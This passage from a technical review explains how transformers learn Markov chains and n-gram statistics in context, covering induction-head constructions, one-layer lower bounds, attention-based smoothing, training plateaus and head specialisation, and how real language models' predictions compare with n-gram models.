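3. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers, gives all the summaries the same length. The inner product of two summaries is then at its maximum only when they are identical, so the head in the second layer can find the exact matches.

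The number of parameters in this network does not depend on k. For 5 tokens and sequences of length 64, the paper's formula gives about 12,000. The required precision grows with k, because the most recent token has very little weight when k is large. For sequences of length T, the construction achieves an error proportional to 1/T if the number of bits per parameter is proportional to log T + k. *What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves that training can find such a solution, but only for order 1 and in a reduced model where training adjusts just the first layer's position scores and the scale of the second layer's attention.

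A transformer may need feed-forward networks and normalisation to do the matching with so few heads. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a two-layer attention-only network with k−3 or fewer heads in the first layer cannot do the matching for order k if that layer's attention depends only on position. Their trained order-1 network largely met this condition, but at higher orders the attention also depended somewhat on the tokens. The theorem covers only the matching mechanism, so it does not rule out such a network reaching the same predictions in another way.

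### Why one layer is not enough

A single-layer transformer cannot estimate a new Markov chain from its prompt unless it is very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* for the simplest version of the problem, in which the network must output the token that followed the most recent occurrence of the current token.

The proof splits the input between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice chooses a string of bits f1, …, fk, and Bob chooses one position i. Together they form the sequence e1 f1 e2 f2 … ek fk ?, in which Bob's symbol ei is a question mark and his other symbols are zeros. The final question mark matches only ei, so the correct output is the bit that follows ei, which is Alice's fi. In a one-layer network, each head computes a weighted average over the input tokens, and the weight of each token depends only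 on that token, its position and the final query. Alice can therefore summarize her contribution to each head as one partial average and one total weight. If Bob receives these numbers for every head, he can finish the calculation and recover any of Alice's bits. The numbers must therefore contain at least k bits of information, about half the length of the sequence.

It follows that the number of heads, times the embedding size, times the bits of precision, must grow in proportion to the length n of the sequence. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding size and about log n bits. The theorem assumes exact answers on every possible input, including Alice and Bob's artificial one. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a similar result that tolerates small errors. A one-layer network with H heads, embedding size d and p bits of precision can compute the frequencies for order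 3 on every sequence of length T, with an error of at most 1/(3T), only if

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

For a network with 8 heads, an embedding size of 512 and 16-bit numbers, the condition fails only for sequences longer than 25,350 tokens. Most experiments with Markov chains use much shorter sequences, so the theorem does not explain why one-layer networks do badly in these experiments.

### Smoothing by attention

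The constructions above reproduce plain frequencies, so their loss is infinite as soon as a context is followed by a token that has not followed it before. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) explains how trained networks do better. It analyses the circuit with k copying heads and one matching head without assuming very large attention weights. The matching head then also gives some weight to earlier contexts that agree with the current one in only some positions.

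For each earlier token x_s, compare the k tokens before it with the last k tokens of the sequence. The attention weight of x_s, before normalisation, is

w_s = exp(sum of β_r over all positions r where the two contexts agree)

where β_1 belongs to the most recent token of the context, β_2 to the one before it, and so on. The network's prediction for token m is

P(m) = [e^κ / V + sum of w_s over all s with x_s = m] / [e^κ + sum of all w_s]

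The two terms with κ come from a start-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. Without this token, both terms are zero.

Suppose that ABCABACBAB comes from a source of order 2, so the current context is AB. Eight tokens have two tokens before them. Let β_1 = β_2 = β, and choose e^β = 3, so that each agreement triples the weight:

| Token | Its context | Agrees with AB in | Weight |
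|---|---|---|---|
| C (3rd) | AB | both positions | 9 |
| A (4th) | BC | neither | 1 |
| B (5th) | CA | neither | 1 |
| A (6th) | AB | both positions | 9 |
| C (7th) | BA | neither | 1 |
| B (8th) | AC | the older position | 3 |
| A (9th) | CB | the recent position | 3 |
| B (10th) | BA | neither | 1 |

The weights add up to 13 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C, out of a total of 28. With β = 10, an exact match has a weight of about 485 million and a partial match 22,000, so practically only the third and sixth tokens count:

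| Next token | Moderate weights (β = 1.1) | Very large weights (β = 10) | Optimal for independent uniform rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.00002 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With very large weights, the network gives B almost no probability because B has never followed AB. Moderate weights bring the prediction close to the optimum. When β = 0, all eight tokens get equal weight, so the prediction matches their overall frequencies.

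This prediction is also a mixture of simpler predictors, as in the classical smoothing method that averages trigram, bigram and unigram estimates. With γ = e^β − 1, which is 2 in this example, a token whose context agrees in both positions has weight (1 + γ)² = 1 + 2γ + γ². We can assign the 1 to the unigram predictor, γ to each of the two predictors that use one context token, and γ² to the predictor that uses both. Over all eight tokens, the unigram predictor gets 8/28 of the total weight, the two one-token predictors together get 12/28, and the full-context predictor gets 8/28.

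This differs from the classical method in two ways. One of the one-token predictors uses only the older token and skips the recent one, which ordinary bigram and trigram counts never do. The shares also adapt to the sequence, while the classical mixture weights are fixed in advance. If the current context has never occurred, the full-context predictor's share is zero and the prediction comes only from the shorter contexts.

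A more direct way to smooth is to attend to the start-of-sequence token. This token matches every context equally well and contributes a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so attending to it has the same effect as adding a constant to every count. The constant is α if the token gets as much weight as α × V exact matches. In the example with β = 10, giving the start token the weight of three exact matches changes the counts from 1, 0 and 1 to 2, 1 and 2, which yields the optimal prediction of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40.

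### Tests with independent and related rows

To see whether trained networks smooth in these ways, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two kinds of two-layer transformer on order-2 chains with five tokens. One was attention-only and matched the theory closely, and the other was a standard transformer with feed-forward networks and normalisation. They also tested a version of the circuit with hand-set weights.

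In the first group of tasks, all rows were independent and uniformly distributed, so adding 1 to every count is optimal. Without a start token, the hand-set circuit with β = 100 behaved like plain counting and did badly on short sequences. It came close to the optimum when β depended on sequence length, and the trained networks learned much the same solution. Partial matches help here only because they come from many unrelated rows, so their successors are spread fairly evenly over the vocabulary and substitute for the added constant.

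As a sequence grows, this substitute should matter less. The paper derives an approximate formula for the best β, assuming all contexts are equally common and independent of each other. For a vocabulary of five tokens and a chain of order 2, the formula implies that one more agreement should multiply the weight by about 5 in a sequence of 32 tokens and by about 85 in a sequence of 1,024. With a start token, the hand-set circuit came close to the optimum even at β = 100, and the trained networks attended almost entirely to exact matches and the start token.

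The second group of tasks used a hierarchical prior, under which related contexts have similar rows. The experimenters drew a base distribution, then a row for each single token centred on that base, and a row for each pair of tokens centred on the row of its more recent token. AB and CB both end in B, so what followed CB is evidence about what will follow AB. All the networks performed about equally well, and clearly better than any estimator that adds a fixed constant to the counts. Their first layers copied the tokens one and two positions back. Their second layers spread attention over full and partial matches even when a start token was available.

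The hand-set circuit had only two trainable numbers in these tasks, β_1 and β_2, yet it matched the fully trained networks. That is good evidence that soft matching accounts for most of their performance. Training made β_1 larger than β_2, which makes sense because contexts with the same recent token have rows drawn around the same centre. It is still not known whether the learned values are optimal. The optimal predictor for this prior has no simple formula, and the reported comparison is only with added constants, not with stronger classical methods such as Kneser–Ney smoothing.

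### When the context length varies

In all these tasks, every prediction depends on the same number of previous tokens. In a variable-order Markov chain, that number varies with the context. For example, in a chain over the letters A, B and C, the next letter may depend only on the current letter if that is B or C, but on the last two letters if the current letter is A. The chain's probability table then has five rows (B, C, AA, BA and CA) instead of the nine in a full order-2 table. The network has to infer from the sequence both which contexts matter and how likely each letter is to follow them.

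The optimal predictor for a standard prior over such chains is context-tree weighting, an algorithm that information theorists developed for data compression. For each context s up to a maximum length D, it computes the probability p_e(s) of all the tokens that followed s, assuming that they came from a single row with a Dirichlet prior. Starting from the longest contexts, it then combines these values:

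p_w(s) = λ × p_e(s) + (1 − λ) × product of p_w over all contexts that extend s by one earlier token

Here λ is the prior probability that the source needs no tokens beyond s. The value for the empty context is the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over all possible sets of contexts. To predict the next token, we compare this value before and after adding a candidate token.

Zhou, Tian and Diggavi tested transformers against this optimum in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning* (2024). They used a three-letter alphabet, contexts of up to five letters and sequences of 1,536 letters. Transformers with two or more layers stayed close to the optimum throughout the sequence, and additional layers helped a little, up to about four. Kneser–Ney smoothing did much worse, even with tuned settings, because it relies on the longest contexts whenever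 it can, which splits the data between contexts that predict the same thing. One-layer transformers predicted only slightly better than a model based on letter frequencies alone.

Attention-only networks also fell well short of the optimum, although they are sufficient for chains of fixed order. This is probably because a network must weight the different context lengths as well as count. Zhou and colleagues constructed a transformer with D + 2 layers that carries out the algorithm exactly, using its feed-forward networks for the weighting. They also showed that a single feed-forward network can learn nearly optimal weights if it receives the counts directly. This makes the success of two-layer transformers plausible, but does not show that trained networks work this way.

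In a related problem, each sequence has a fixed order that is not given to the network. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a mixture of orders follow the optimal strategy, which weights each order by how well it explains the whole sequence. This requires the rows for all contexts, whereas an ordinary induction head estimates only the row for the current context. The paper shows that V heads in the second layer, one for each token, can supply all the rows of a bigram table.

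### Structure shared across the table

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested several ways to relate the rows of a table besides the hierarchical prior. In one of its sources, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of hidden states, one with 2 possible values and one with 8. Each state follows its own Markov chain, and the assignment of tokens to pairs changes with every sequence. An unrestricted table for 16 tokens has 240 free probabilities, while the two small chains have 58 in total, so a predictor that discovers the pairs can learn much faster.

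Feder and Urbanke measured how many bits per token each predictor lost compared with one that knew the true probabilities. After 1,024 tokens, the optimal predictor lost 0.038 bits, and a predictor that was optimal for unrestricted tables lost 0.124. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, so they gained nothing from the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040 in both runs. When the assignment of tokens to pairs stayed the same in all sequences, two layers were enough to come fairly close to the optimum.

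The optimal predictor also helped predict how networks behave on sequences unlike those in training. One test used networks trained with a fixed assignment and changed the source after 256 tokens without any signal. Replacing the transition tables of both hidden chains should increase the optimal predictor's loss by 0.345 bits per token at position 1,024, twice as much as replacing one. The transformer's loss increased by 0.350 bits. Another test shuffled the token labels, so the tokens no longer split into two independent chains. A predictor that still assumes two chains cannot recover the lost information, however long the sequence is. For one setting, the calculated permanent loss was 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309. The network had thus learned the assumptions of its training data along with the method of estimation, and it made nearly the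 same errors as the optimal predictor when those assumptions were false.

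## Why does training on Markov data stall before it improves?

Training can stall when a network predicts from too little context, because small changes to its weights barely lower the loss even though much better weights exist. On Markov data, a stalled network typically predicts from overall token frequencies or, if the data come from a trigram model, predicts like a bigram model. It usually improves after a delay, but in one simple case it can stay stuck permanently.

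Each training step follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest and how steeply it changes. A point where the gradient is zero is called a stationary point. It is a local minimum if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and a saddle point if some small changes lower the loss and others raise it. Training can get stuck at a local minimum, but a saddle point usually only delays it.

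### A chain that traps a small transformer

Take a fixed Markov chain with two symbols, 0 and 1. It switches from 0 to 1 with probability p = 0.7 and from 1 to 0 with probability q = 0.8. In the long run, 1s make up p/(p+q) = 0.467 of the sequence. A model that ignores the current symbol can do no better than predict 1 with this probability every time:

| Predictor | Probability of 1 after a 0 | Probability of 1 after a 1 | Loss (nats) |
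|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the current symbol | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.691 |
| Optimal | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.559 |

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Predicting a fair coin toss gives a loss of 0.693 nats, so the first predictor has learned almost nothing.

*Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can get stuck at this predictor. This requires switching probabilities that add up to more than 1, as they do here, and tied weights, which means that the network uses the same numbers to embed a symbol at the input and to score it at the output. Many large language models tie their weights to save parameters.

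A simplified version of the network shows what goes wrong. The team noticed that the weight matrices of their trained networks had a very simple structure, and that attention contributed almost nothing, since the current symbol is all a first-order chain requires. In a follow-up paper, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, therefore reduced the network to two numbers: e, the size of the embedding, and w, the strength of the feed-forward network. The network's score for 1 is the logarithm of the odds it gives to a 1. When the current symbol changes from 0 to 1, this score changes by

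e² × (1 + 2w|w|)

The embedding appears squared because tied weights use it twice. The correct change in log-odds is log(0.2/0.8) − log(0.7/0.3) = −2.23. It is negative because the chain tends to switch, so a 1 makes another 1 less likely.

At the start of training, e and w are close to zero. The bracket is then close to 1, so the formula gives a small positive change, which has the wrong sign. Making e larger would increase the error, so training shrinks e to zero, and the network no longer distinguishes the two symbols. To get the sign right, w has to fall below −0.71. With w = −1, for example, e = 1.49 gives the optimal predictor. But near e = 0, no small change to the weights leads to that predictor.

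The problem does not arise for a chain that tends to stay in its current state. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the correct change is +2.23, so training makes e larger from the start. Experiments on the full one-layer network are consistent with this account. The network reached the optimum for p = 0.2 and q = 0.3 but got stuck for p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, where its output depended almost entirely on a constant term.

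### Untying the weights and changing the start

If the input and output weights are separate, their product can be negative, so the feed-forward part no longer has to reverse the sign. Makkuva and colleagues prove that the local minimum then becomes a saddle point. In their experiments, networks with untied weights reached the optimum whether p + q was above or below 1.

With tied weights, the outcome depends on the starting point. Makkuva and colleagues worked out where training leads from every possible start in the two-number model, assuming infinitely small steps. When p + q is above 1, every start with w ≥ 0 ends at a poor solution. A start with w between −0.71 and 0 reaches the optimum only if e is large enough:

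|e| > √(w² − log(−w) − 0.847)

For w = −0.02, e must exceed 1.75 to avoid the trap. The standard practice is to draw all starting weights at random from a narrow range around zero, which almost always leads to the trap. The two-number model also has local minima when p + q is below 1, but these lie at w below −0.71, and training from the usual small starting weights does not reach them.

The team used this analysis to choose better starting weights for the full one-layer network. They set every entry of the embedding to 0.5, every entry of the first feed-forward matrix to 1, and every entry of the second to −1. On the chain with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the network reached the optimal loss from these weights, but reached only the frequency predictor's loss from the standard ones. The team fully worked out where each starting point leads only for the model without attention. When they add a third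 parameter for attention, they prove that training always converges to a stationary point, but not which starting points lead to which stationary points.

Makkuva and colleagues found that adding layers also removed the trap in practice. With two or more layers, the transformer's loss plateaued at that of the frequency predictor and then fell to the optimum, for any values of p and q. No proof explains why depth helps.

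Transformers had more trouble with second-order chains. When the next symbol depended only on the symbol before the current one, transformers of every depth tested settled on predicting the overall symbol frequencies, even with untied weights and p + q below 1. Restricting attention to recent symbols allowed the networks to learn the chain. A one-layer network learned it with a window of up to about 50 symbols but not with a window of 100, and deeper networks needed shorter windows. A likely reason is that an untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so in a long window the one useful symbol has little influence on the output.

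Some of these failures may have been long plateaus, since Rajaraman and colleagues' networks did learn higher-order chains after longer training. But each sequence in that experiment had a new transition table, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### Plateaus at simpler predictors

When the table changes with every sequence, the network has to build an induction head, and it does so in stages. Edelman and colleagues compared a two-layer network's predictions during training with three simple strategies. At first the network gave all tokens equal probability. Its loss then dropped quickly as it learned to predict from the token frequencies in the current sequence (the unigram strategy). After a long period with little improvement, the loss dropped again, and the predictions came close to those of the bigram strategy. The loss of one-layer networks never dropped a second time.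 On trigram sources, a network with three heads per layer went through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages.

The unigram stage could help networks learn the bigram strategy or delay them. To find out, the researchers varied the training chains, from ones where token frequencies don't help predict the next token to ones where they are all that is needed. Networks trained on chains with uninformative frequencies learned the bigram strategy much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the unigram strategy delays learning, but the evidence isn't conclusive because changing the chains may affect training in other ways.

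The delay probably arises because the layer that fetches the previous token and the layer that matches it with the current one depend on each other. Edelman and colleagues analysed this in a stripped-down model with no softmax. It has one weight for each distance the first layer can look back, and a small matrix that says how well each pair of tokens matches. For chains with two states and equal starting weights, they calculated the first two training steps:

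1. In the first step, the matching matrix moves in the right direction. The weights for matching a token with itself grow about four times as much as the others. The first layer gets no useful signal, and mostly learns to look at the current position.
2. In the second step, the improved matching matrix gives the first layer a useful signal, and the weight for the previous token becomes the largest.

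If the first step is small, the matching matrix stays nearly uniform, so every earlier position counts as a match. The model then just counts tokens, which is the unigram strategy. The researchers believe something similar delays real transformers, although the simplified model spent little or no time at the unigram stage.

The calculation also predicted a side effect: the first layer should start to attend to tokens three, five and seven steps back as well as the previous token, although these extra positions aren't useful. In a two-state chain, symbols m steps apart have a correlation of λ^m, where λ = 1 − p − q. The signal for attending m steps back is roughly this correlation times λ, the correlation between the current symbol and the next, which gives λ^(m+1). Across random chains, λ is positive about as often as negative, so the signal tends to cancel out when m is even. When m is odd,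 the exponent is even, so the signal is always positive, and it is largest at m = 1. Real transformers showed the same odd-distance pattern shortly before the second drop in the loss, which is good evidence that the simple model captures part of what happens in them.

### Why the gradient almost vanishes

Edelman and colleagues analyze two steps on two-state chains, while Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus for any order and any vocabulary. They prove that sub-n-grams, the predictors that use only part of the relevant context, are near-stationary points of the loss. The gradient at these points approaches zero as sequences get longer and attention gets sharper.

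The proof starts from a formula for the gradient. For any single weight θ in the network, the gradient of the loss is the average over all sequences of

sum over tokens m of (predicted probability of m − true probability of m) × (change in log predicted probability of m per unit of θ)

The gradient for a weight adds up the network's error times the sensitivity of its prediction to that weight, across the training examples. The gradient can therefore vanish even when the errors are large, if these products cancel out.

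Suppose that the source is a trigram model and the network has learned only the bigram strategy. After AB the next token is A with probability 0.9, after CB it is A with probability 0.1, and both contexts are equally common. The network sees only the B and predicts A with probability 0.5:

| Context | True probability of A | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| CB | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

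If the prediction is equally sensitive to a weight in both contexts, the two contributions to that weight's gradient add up to zero. A useful change would have to raise the prediction after AB and lower it after CB, but no small change to a single weight does both.

To show that the sensitivity is the same, Varre and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it predicts like a k-gram model. The first-layer heads that would fetch older tokens output zeros, and the second layer ignores the places where their output would go. The sensitivity then depends only on the last k−1 tokens.

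One reason training stalls is that older tokens can affect the output only if both layers change together. If a switched-off head begins to fetch an older token, the second layer still does not use it. If the second layer begins to compare older tokens, its inputs for them are all zeros. The gradient for both changes is therefore zero.

The other reason is that, because of the softmax, a small change to the network's parameters hardly affects an attention weight that is close to zero. So only the positions that already receive attention matter for such a change, and these all have the same recent context as the current position.

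For sequences of length T and attention scores of scale c, the theorem bounds the gradient's size by two terms. The first is proportional to √c times the average squared error of the k-gram frequencies. This error shrinks as the sequence provides more counts. The second is proportional to T√c × e^(−c) and comes from the small amount of attention the softmax leaves on the wrong positions. If c grows in proportion to T, both terms approach zero.

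The theorem holds for a simplified transformer in which first-layer attention depends only on position and the layers keep the outputs of different heads separate instead of adding them. It also assumes unlimited training data. It describes the loss around certain weights, but does not prove that training reaches them or show how long it stays there or how it leaves. Under some further assumptions, predictors that skip tokens are also near-stationary, such as one that uses only the token two back. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of the possible plateaus a network will visit.

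Varre and colleagues trained the simplified network, with two heads in its first layer, on sequences of 32 tokens, drawing a new trigram table over five symbols for each sequence. At the start, both heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. During the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token, so one of them was redundant. The second head moved to the token two back only late in training, and the loss then fell to its final level. Ordinary attention-only transformers went through the same stages. In a similar experiment with a 4-gram source, the plateaus in the loss matched the losses of the unigram, bigram and trigram predictors.

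These sequences are short, whereas the theorem assumes infinite length. With five symbols there are 25 possible two-token contexts, so a sequence of 32 tokens contains each one only about once on average. The plateaus still appear, which suggests that the cancellation of errors matters more than reaching the infinite-length limit. What the networks compute at this length is less clear, since plain trigram frequencies are very unreliable after so few tokens.

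### Heads that compete before they specialise

The redundant head in this experiment is part of a more general pattern. Yüksel and colleagues studied how several heads come to do different jobs, using a task that needs only one layer. Their source is the fixed order-12 chain with three groups of positions described earlier. If we write each token as a list with a single 1, the scores for the next token are

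A1 × (average of the last 4 tokens) + A2 × (average of the 4 before) + A3 × (average of the 4 before those)

and the softmax turns them into probabilities. A1, A2 and A3 are fixed random matrices. They differ in scale by a constant factor, so the most recent group has the most influence and the oldest has the least.

A single attention layer with three heads can solve this task if each head averages over one group and applies the matching matrix. Other solutions also exist. For example, a simpler source might have scores A1 × (last token) + A2 × (token before). Two heads can reproduce these scores by each attending to one position. They can also do so if one head puts 2/3 of its attention on the last token and 1/3 on the one before, with the matrix 2A1 − A2, while the other reverses these shares and uses 2A2 − A1. The two solutions give identical predictions, so they have the same loss. In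 the experiments with separate groups, however, training always led to the solution with one group per head.

The three heads did not divide the work from the start:

| Training time | What the three heads attend to |
|---|---|
| 0 | All positions equally |
| 60 | All three on the most influential group, with a little attention on the second |
| 300 | Two on the most influential group, one on the second |
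| 1,000 | One on each group |

The researchers call the first phase competitive, because all heads learn the same pattern, and the later phase cooperative. The heads have the same structure and start with nearly the same weights, so at first they receive nearly the same gradient, which is strongest for the most influential group.

Yüksel and colleagues also compared the network with transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. During training, the full network's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The short-context models also had to learn the matrices from data, so the match suggests that the full network learns the attention patterns and the matrices together. If it learned all the attention patterns first and the matrices later, it would not resemble a well-trained short-context model partway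 through training.

### What the stages depend on

To see which parts of the transformer produce the stages, the researchers removed layer normalisation and the skip connections, and merged the query and key matrices into one. None of these changes made much difference, alone or together. The stages also appeared when they reversed the order of influence, let the groups overlap, gave tokens within a group unequal weights or added more heads.

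With smaller random starting weights for attention, the heads took longer to separate and the stages lasted longer. When these weights were exactly zero, the network learned only the first pattern and then stopped improving, because identical heads receive identical gradients and so stay identical unless something disturbs them.

The stages also depend on how much the groups differ in influence. When each group had 1.5 times the influence of the next, the network went through three clear stages. At a factor of 1.3, the stages were less distinct. When all groups had equal influence, there were only two stages: the network learned one group, determined by chance, in one stage and the other two together in the other.

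With less training data, the network completed fewer stages before its loss on new text stopped improving. At that point, it resembled a model with a shorter context. This may be useful because a short-context predictor often does better when data are scarce, as in the earlier error estimates for trigram and bigram tables. Early stopping, the standard practice of ending training at the best validation loss, could so select a suitable context length automatically. With 600 training samples, the network put little attention on the third group even when it trained past the best validation loss and its matrices began to fit noise.

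### The same stages as a factorisation problem

The full network is too complicated for an exact analysis, so Yüksel and colleagues replaced the task with a simpler one, in which the network predicts a list of numbers instead of a token and is trained to minimize the squared error. Each group consists of a single position, attention depends only on position, and the input tokens are uncorrelated.

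Under these conditions, training amounts to tensor factorisation. The target is a stack of matrices, one for each position, and only those at the relevant positions are nonzero. Each head contributes one matrix V, multiplied at each position by the head's attention to that position. Apart from a constant for the noise, the loss is half the squared distance between the target stack and the sum of the heads' contributions.

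An example with two heads shows how the stages arise. Suppose the target is 4P at position 1 and 2Q at position 2, where P and Q are matrices of norm 1 that are orthogonal to each other, meaning their inner product is zero. With both heads at zero, the loss is ½(4² + 2²) = 10.

1. Both heads turn to position 1, because its matrix is larger. Each learns 2P, which gives the required 4P in total. The loss falls to ½ × 2² = 2. The gradient is now zero, so training stalls.
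2. A small difference between the heads grows. One head, which the paper calls the offshooting head, begins to learn Q and moves some attention to position 2. While it still attends partly to position 1, it also adds some Q there, where none belongs.
3. The other head compensates. If the offshooting head has the matrix 2Q and divides its attention equally, it adds an unwanted Q at position 1. The best response of the other head is 4P − Q, which cancels the error.
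4. The offshooting head ends up with the matrix 2Q and all its attention on position 2. The other head returns to 4P, and the loss is zero.

The compensation in the third step is a specific prediction about the weights. Yüksel and colleagues also found this compensation in a minimal transformer trained on the original token-prediction task. This supports the theory more strongly than the stages alone, since many mechanisms could produce a loss curve with steps.

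The theory consists of several theorems that each cover part of the process. All of them use the simplified task and assume infinitely small training steps and unlimited data. They also assume orthogonal matrices of different sizes, like P and Q in the example. Beyond that, their assumptions differ:

| Result | Additional assumptions |
|---|---|
| All heads converge to the most influential pattern | The heads start exactly equal and already lean at least as much towards this pattern as towards any other |
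| Nearly equal heads stay close to this path for a limited time | The initial differences are small |
| Once the first pattern is learned, the network stays close to an idealised path with one offshooting head for a limited time | The other heads start almost fully settled on the first pattern, and the offshooting head keeps a minimum distance from it |
| The offshooting head learns the second pattern completely | The other heads adjust instantly, and the offshooting head already leans towards the second pattern, pays some attention to other positions and never returns to the first |

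The guaranteed time in the second row grows only logarithmically as the initial differences shrink, so reducing them from one thousandth to one billionth triples it. This fits the experiments, in which smaller starting weights delayed the next stage but did not prevent it.

The last result needs its condition about other positions because the heads can minimise the loss without specialising. In the example, the predictions would already be perfect if the offshooting head kept half its attention on position 1, with the matrix 4Q, and the other head used 4P − 2Q. The proof shows that a little attention on other positions pushes the offshooting head away from such mixtures and towards position 2.

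The theorems do not prove that an ordinary transformer starting from random weights passes through all the stages. They also assume uncorrelated inputs, although the tokens of a Markov chain depend on each other. The experiments suggest that the same mechanism works without this assumption.

### Proofs that training succeeds

Other researchers have proved that training does find an induction head, usually under conditions that make the task easier. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can*, Nichani, Damian and Lee showed in 2024 that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer learns an induction head for first-order chains. They analyzed sequences in which each token depends on one earlier token, of which Markov chains are a special case. Like the theorem on sub-n-grams, their analysis relies on very long sequences.

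The 2024 proof by Chen, Sheen and colleagues covers higher-order Markov chains, but Varre and colleagues point out that it assumes the network is trained in three separate phases and starts with each head already attending to a different token. This setup removes the competition between heads, and with it the plateaus. The proof shows that gradient-based training can find the right solution, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training stalls first.

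Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyse an attention-only network whose parts all train together. Their theory covers tasks in which the next token depends on a few short blocks of earlier tokens, including in-context n-grams and simple lookup tasks. Only the relations between tokens matter in these tasks, so consistently renaming the tokens doesn't change the rule. The paper uses this symmetry to describe training with a small set of numbers instead of millions of weights. Each number measures how strongly a head performs one elementary operation, such as matching identical tokens or looking one position back. If the weights start in a form that these numbers describe completely, gradient descent keeps them in that form.

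This description lets researchers study competition between whole circuits. In Yüksel and colleagues' task, identical heads compete to learn the same pattern and later specialise. Musat and colleagues find that when several different circuits could each solve a task, the starting weights determine which one wins. The boundaries between the regions of starting weights that lead to each circuit are sharp, so a small difference in those weights can change the result. They also prove that the statistics of the training data influence whether a network learns to use its context or to store associations in its weights. The theory does not guarantee that a network with ordinary random starting weights will move towards the simple form, although the experiments suggest that it does.

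## Do language models trained on real text behave like n-gram models?

Language models trained on real text go through stages similar to those of models trained on Markov data. Early in training they predict much like a unigram model, then like a bigram model, and later more like n-gram models with longer contexts. Fully trained models still contain circuits that handle n-grams, but n-gram statistics account for only part of their predictions.

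### From word frequencies to longer contexts

The text that models generate shows the early stages. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five transformers with 124 million parameters on web text and saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps they repeated common phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". After 10,000 steps they mostly wrote coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

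Chang and colleagues also compared the language models' log-probabilities for individual tokens with those from n-gram counts of the same training text. The correlation with the unigram model peaked around step 1,000, followed by the peaks for bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams in that order. The five language models agreed with each other most closely near the unigram peak, diverged until about the 5-gram peak, and then became steadily more alike. By then their correlation with the 5-gram model was falling, so they were apparently converging on something that 5-gram counts do not capture.

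In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same sequence of peaks in a much wider range of models. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, including some from GPT-2 models and from Pythia, a family of openly available transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained 18 small models, six each with the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads and instead carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next.

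The test set contained more than 110,000 words, all from sentences that did not appear in the training data. For each word, the researchers used the model's own training corpus to compute n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, falling back on a shorter context when the full one had no matches. In every model, the correlation with higher-order n-grams peaked later than the correlation with lower-order ones. Larger models ended up about as close to the higher-order n-gram models as smaller ones did, but further from the unigram and bigram models.

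The three architectures saw the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards their predictions correlated with each other at 0.93 or more. Two of the architectures have no attention heads, so competition between heads, which helps explain the stages on synthetic data, cannot be the whole explanation here. On real text, unlike on synthetic data, the average loss falls smoothly, without long plateaus, and the sequence of stages shows up only when researchers compare the predictions with those of n-gram models.

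### What "98% of the variance" means

Michaelov and colleagues report in their abstract that three simple heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour. The figure comes from a linear regression that predicts the log-probability a model gives to each test word. Its three inputs are the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. The researchers fitted a separate regression for every checkpoint.

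The 98% applies only near the unigram peak, when a model has learned little beyond word frequencies. Even there, the share of variance explained ranged from 86% to 98%, depending on the model. It then dropped sharply, soon levelling off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and falling furthest in the largest models, though never below 50%. A regression that explains 98% of the variance has a typical error of about 14% of the original spread in log-probabilities, compared with 71% for one that explains 50%. For the most capable models, the heuristics therefore give only a rough idea of the probability a word will receive.

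The share also reflects more than n-grams, because similarity in meaning can depend on words anywhere earlier in the sentence. It covers only the probability of the word that actually came next, not the probabilities of the alternatives. And a regression can fit perfectly even when the two models' probabilities differ a lot. If a language model gave a word a probability of 0.01 whenever the n-gram model gave it 0.1, and 0.04 whenever the n-gram model gave it 0.2, its log-probabilities would always be exactly twice the n-gram model's, and the correlation would be 1.

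A high correlation doesn't show how a model arrives at its predictions. After "the United", a trigram table and a model that has learned geography will both predict "States". N-gram predictions are fairly accurate, so any other accurate predictor will agree with them to some extent. The test set probably increased the agreement, because it gave the models no context beyond a single sentence. A language model's main advantage over a 5-gram model is that it can use earlier sentences and paragraphs.

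### Testing models on text with nothing but n-grams

In an earlier experiment, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on text generated by n-gram models of Pythia's training corpus, instead of correlating predictions (*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*). Text from a bigram model matches the corpus's bigram statistics but has no further structure. The lowest achievable average loss was 2.89 bits per byte for unigram text and 2.04 for bigram text.

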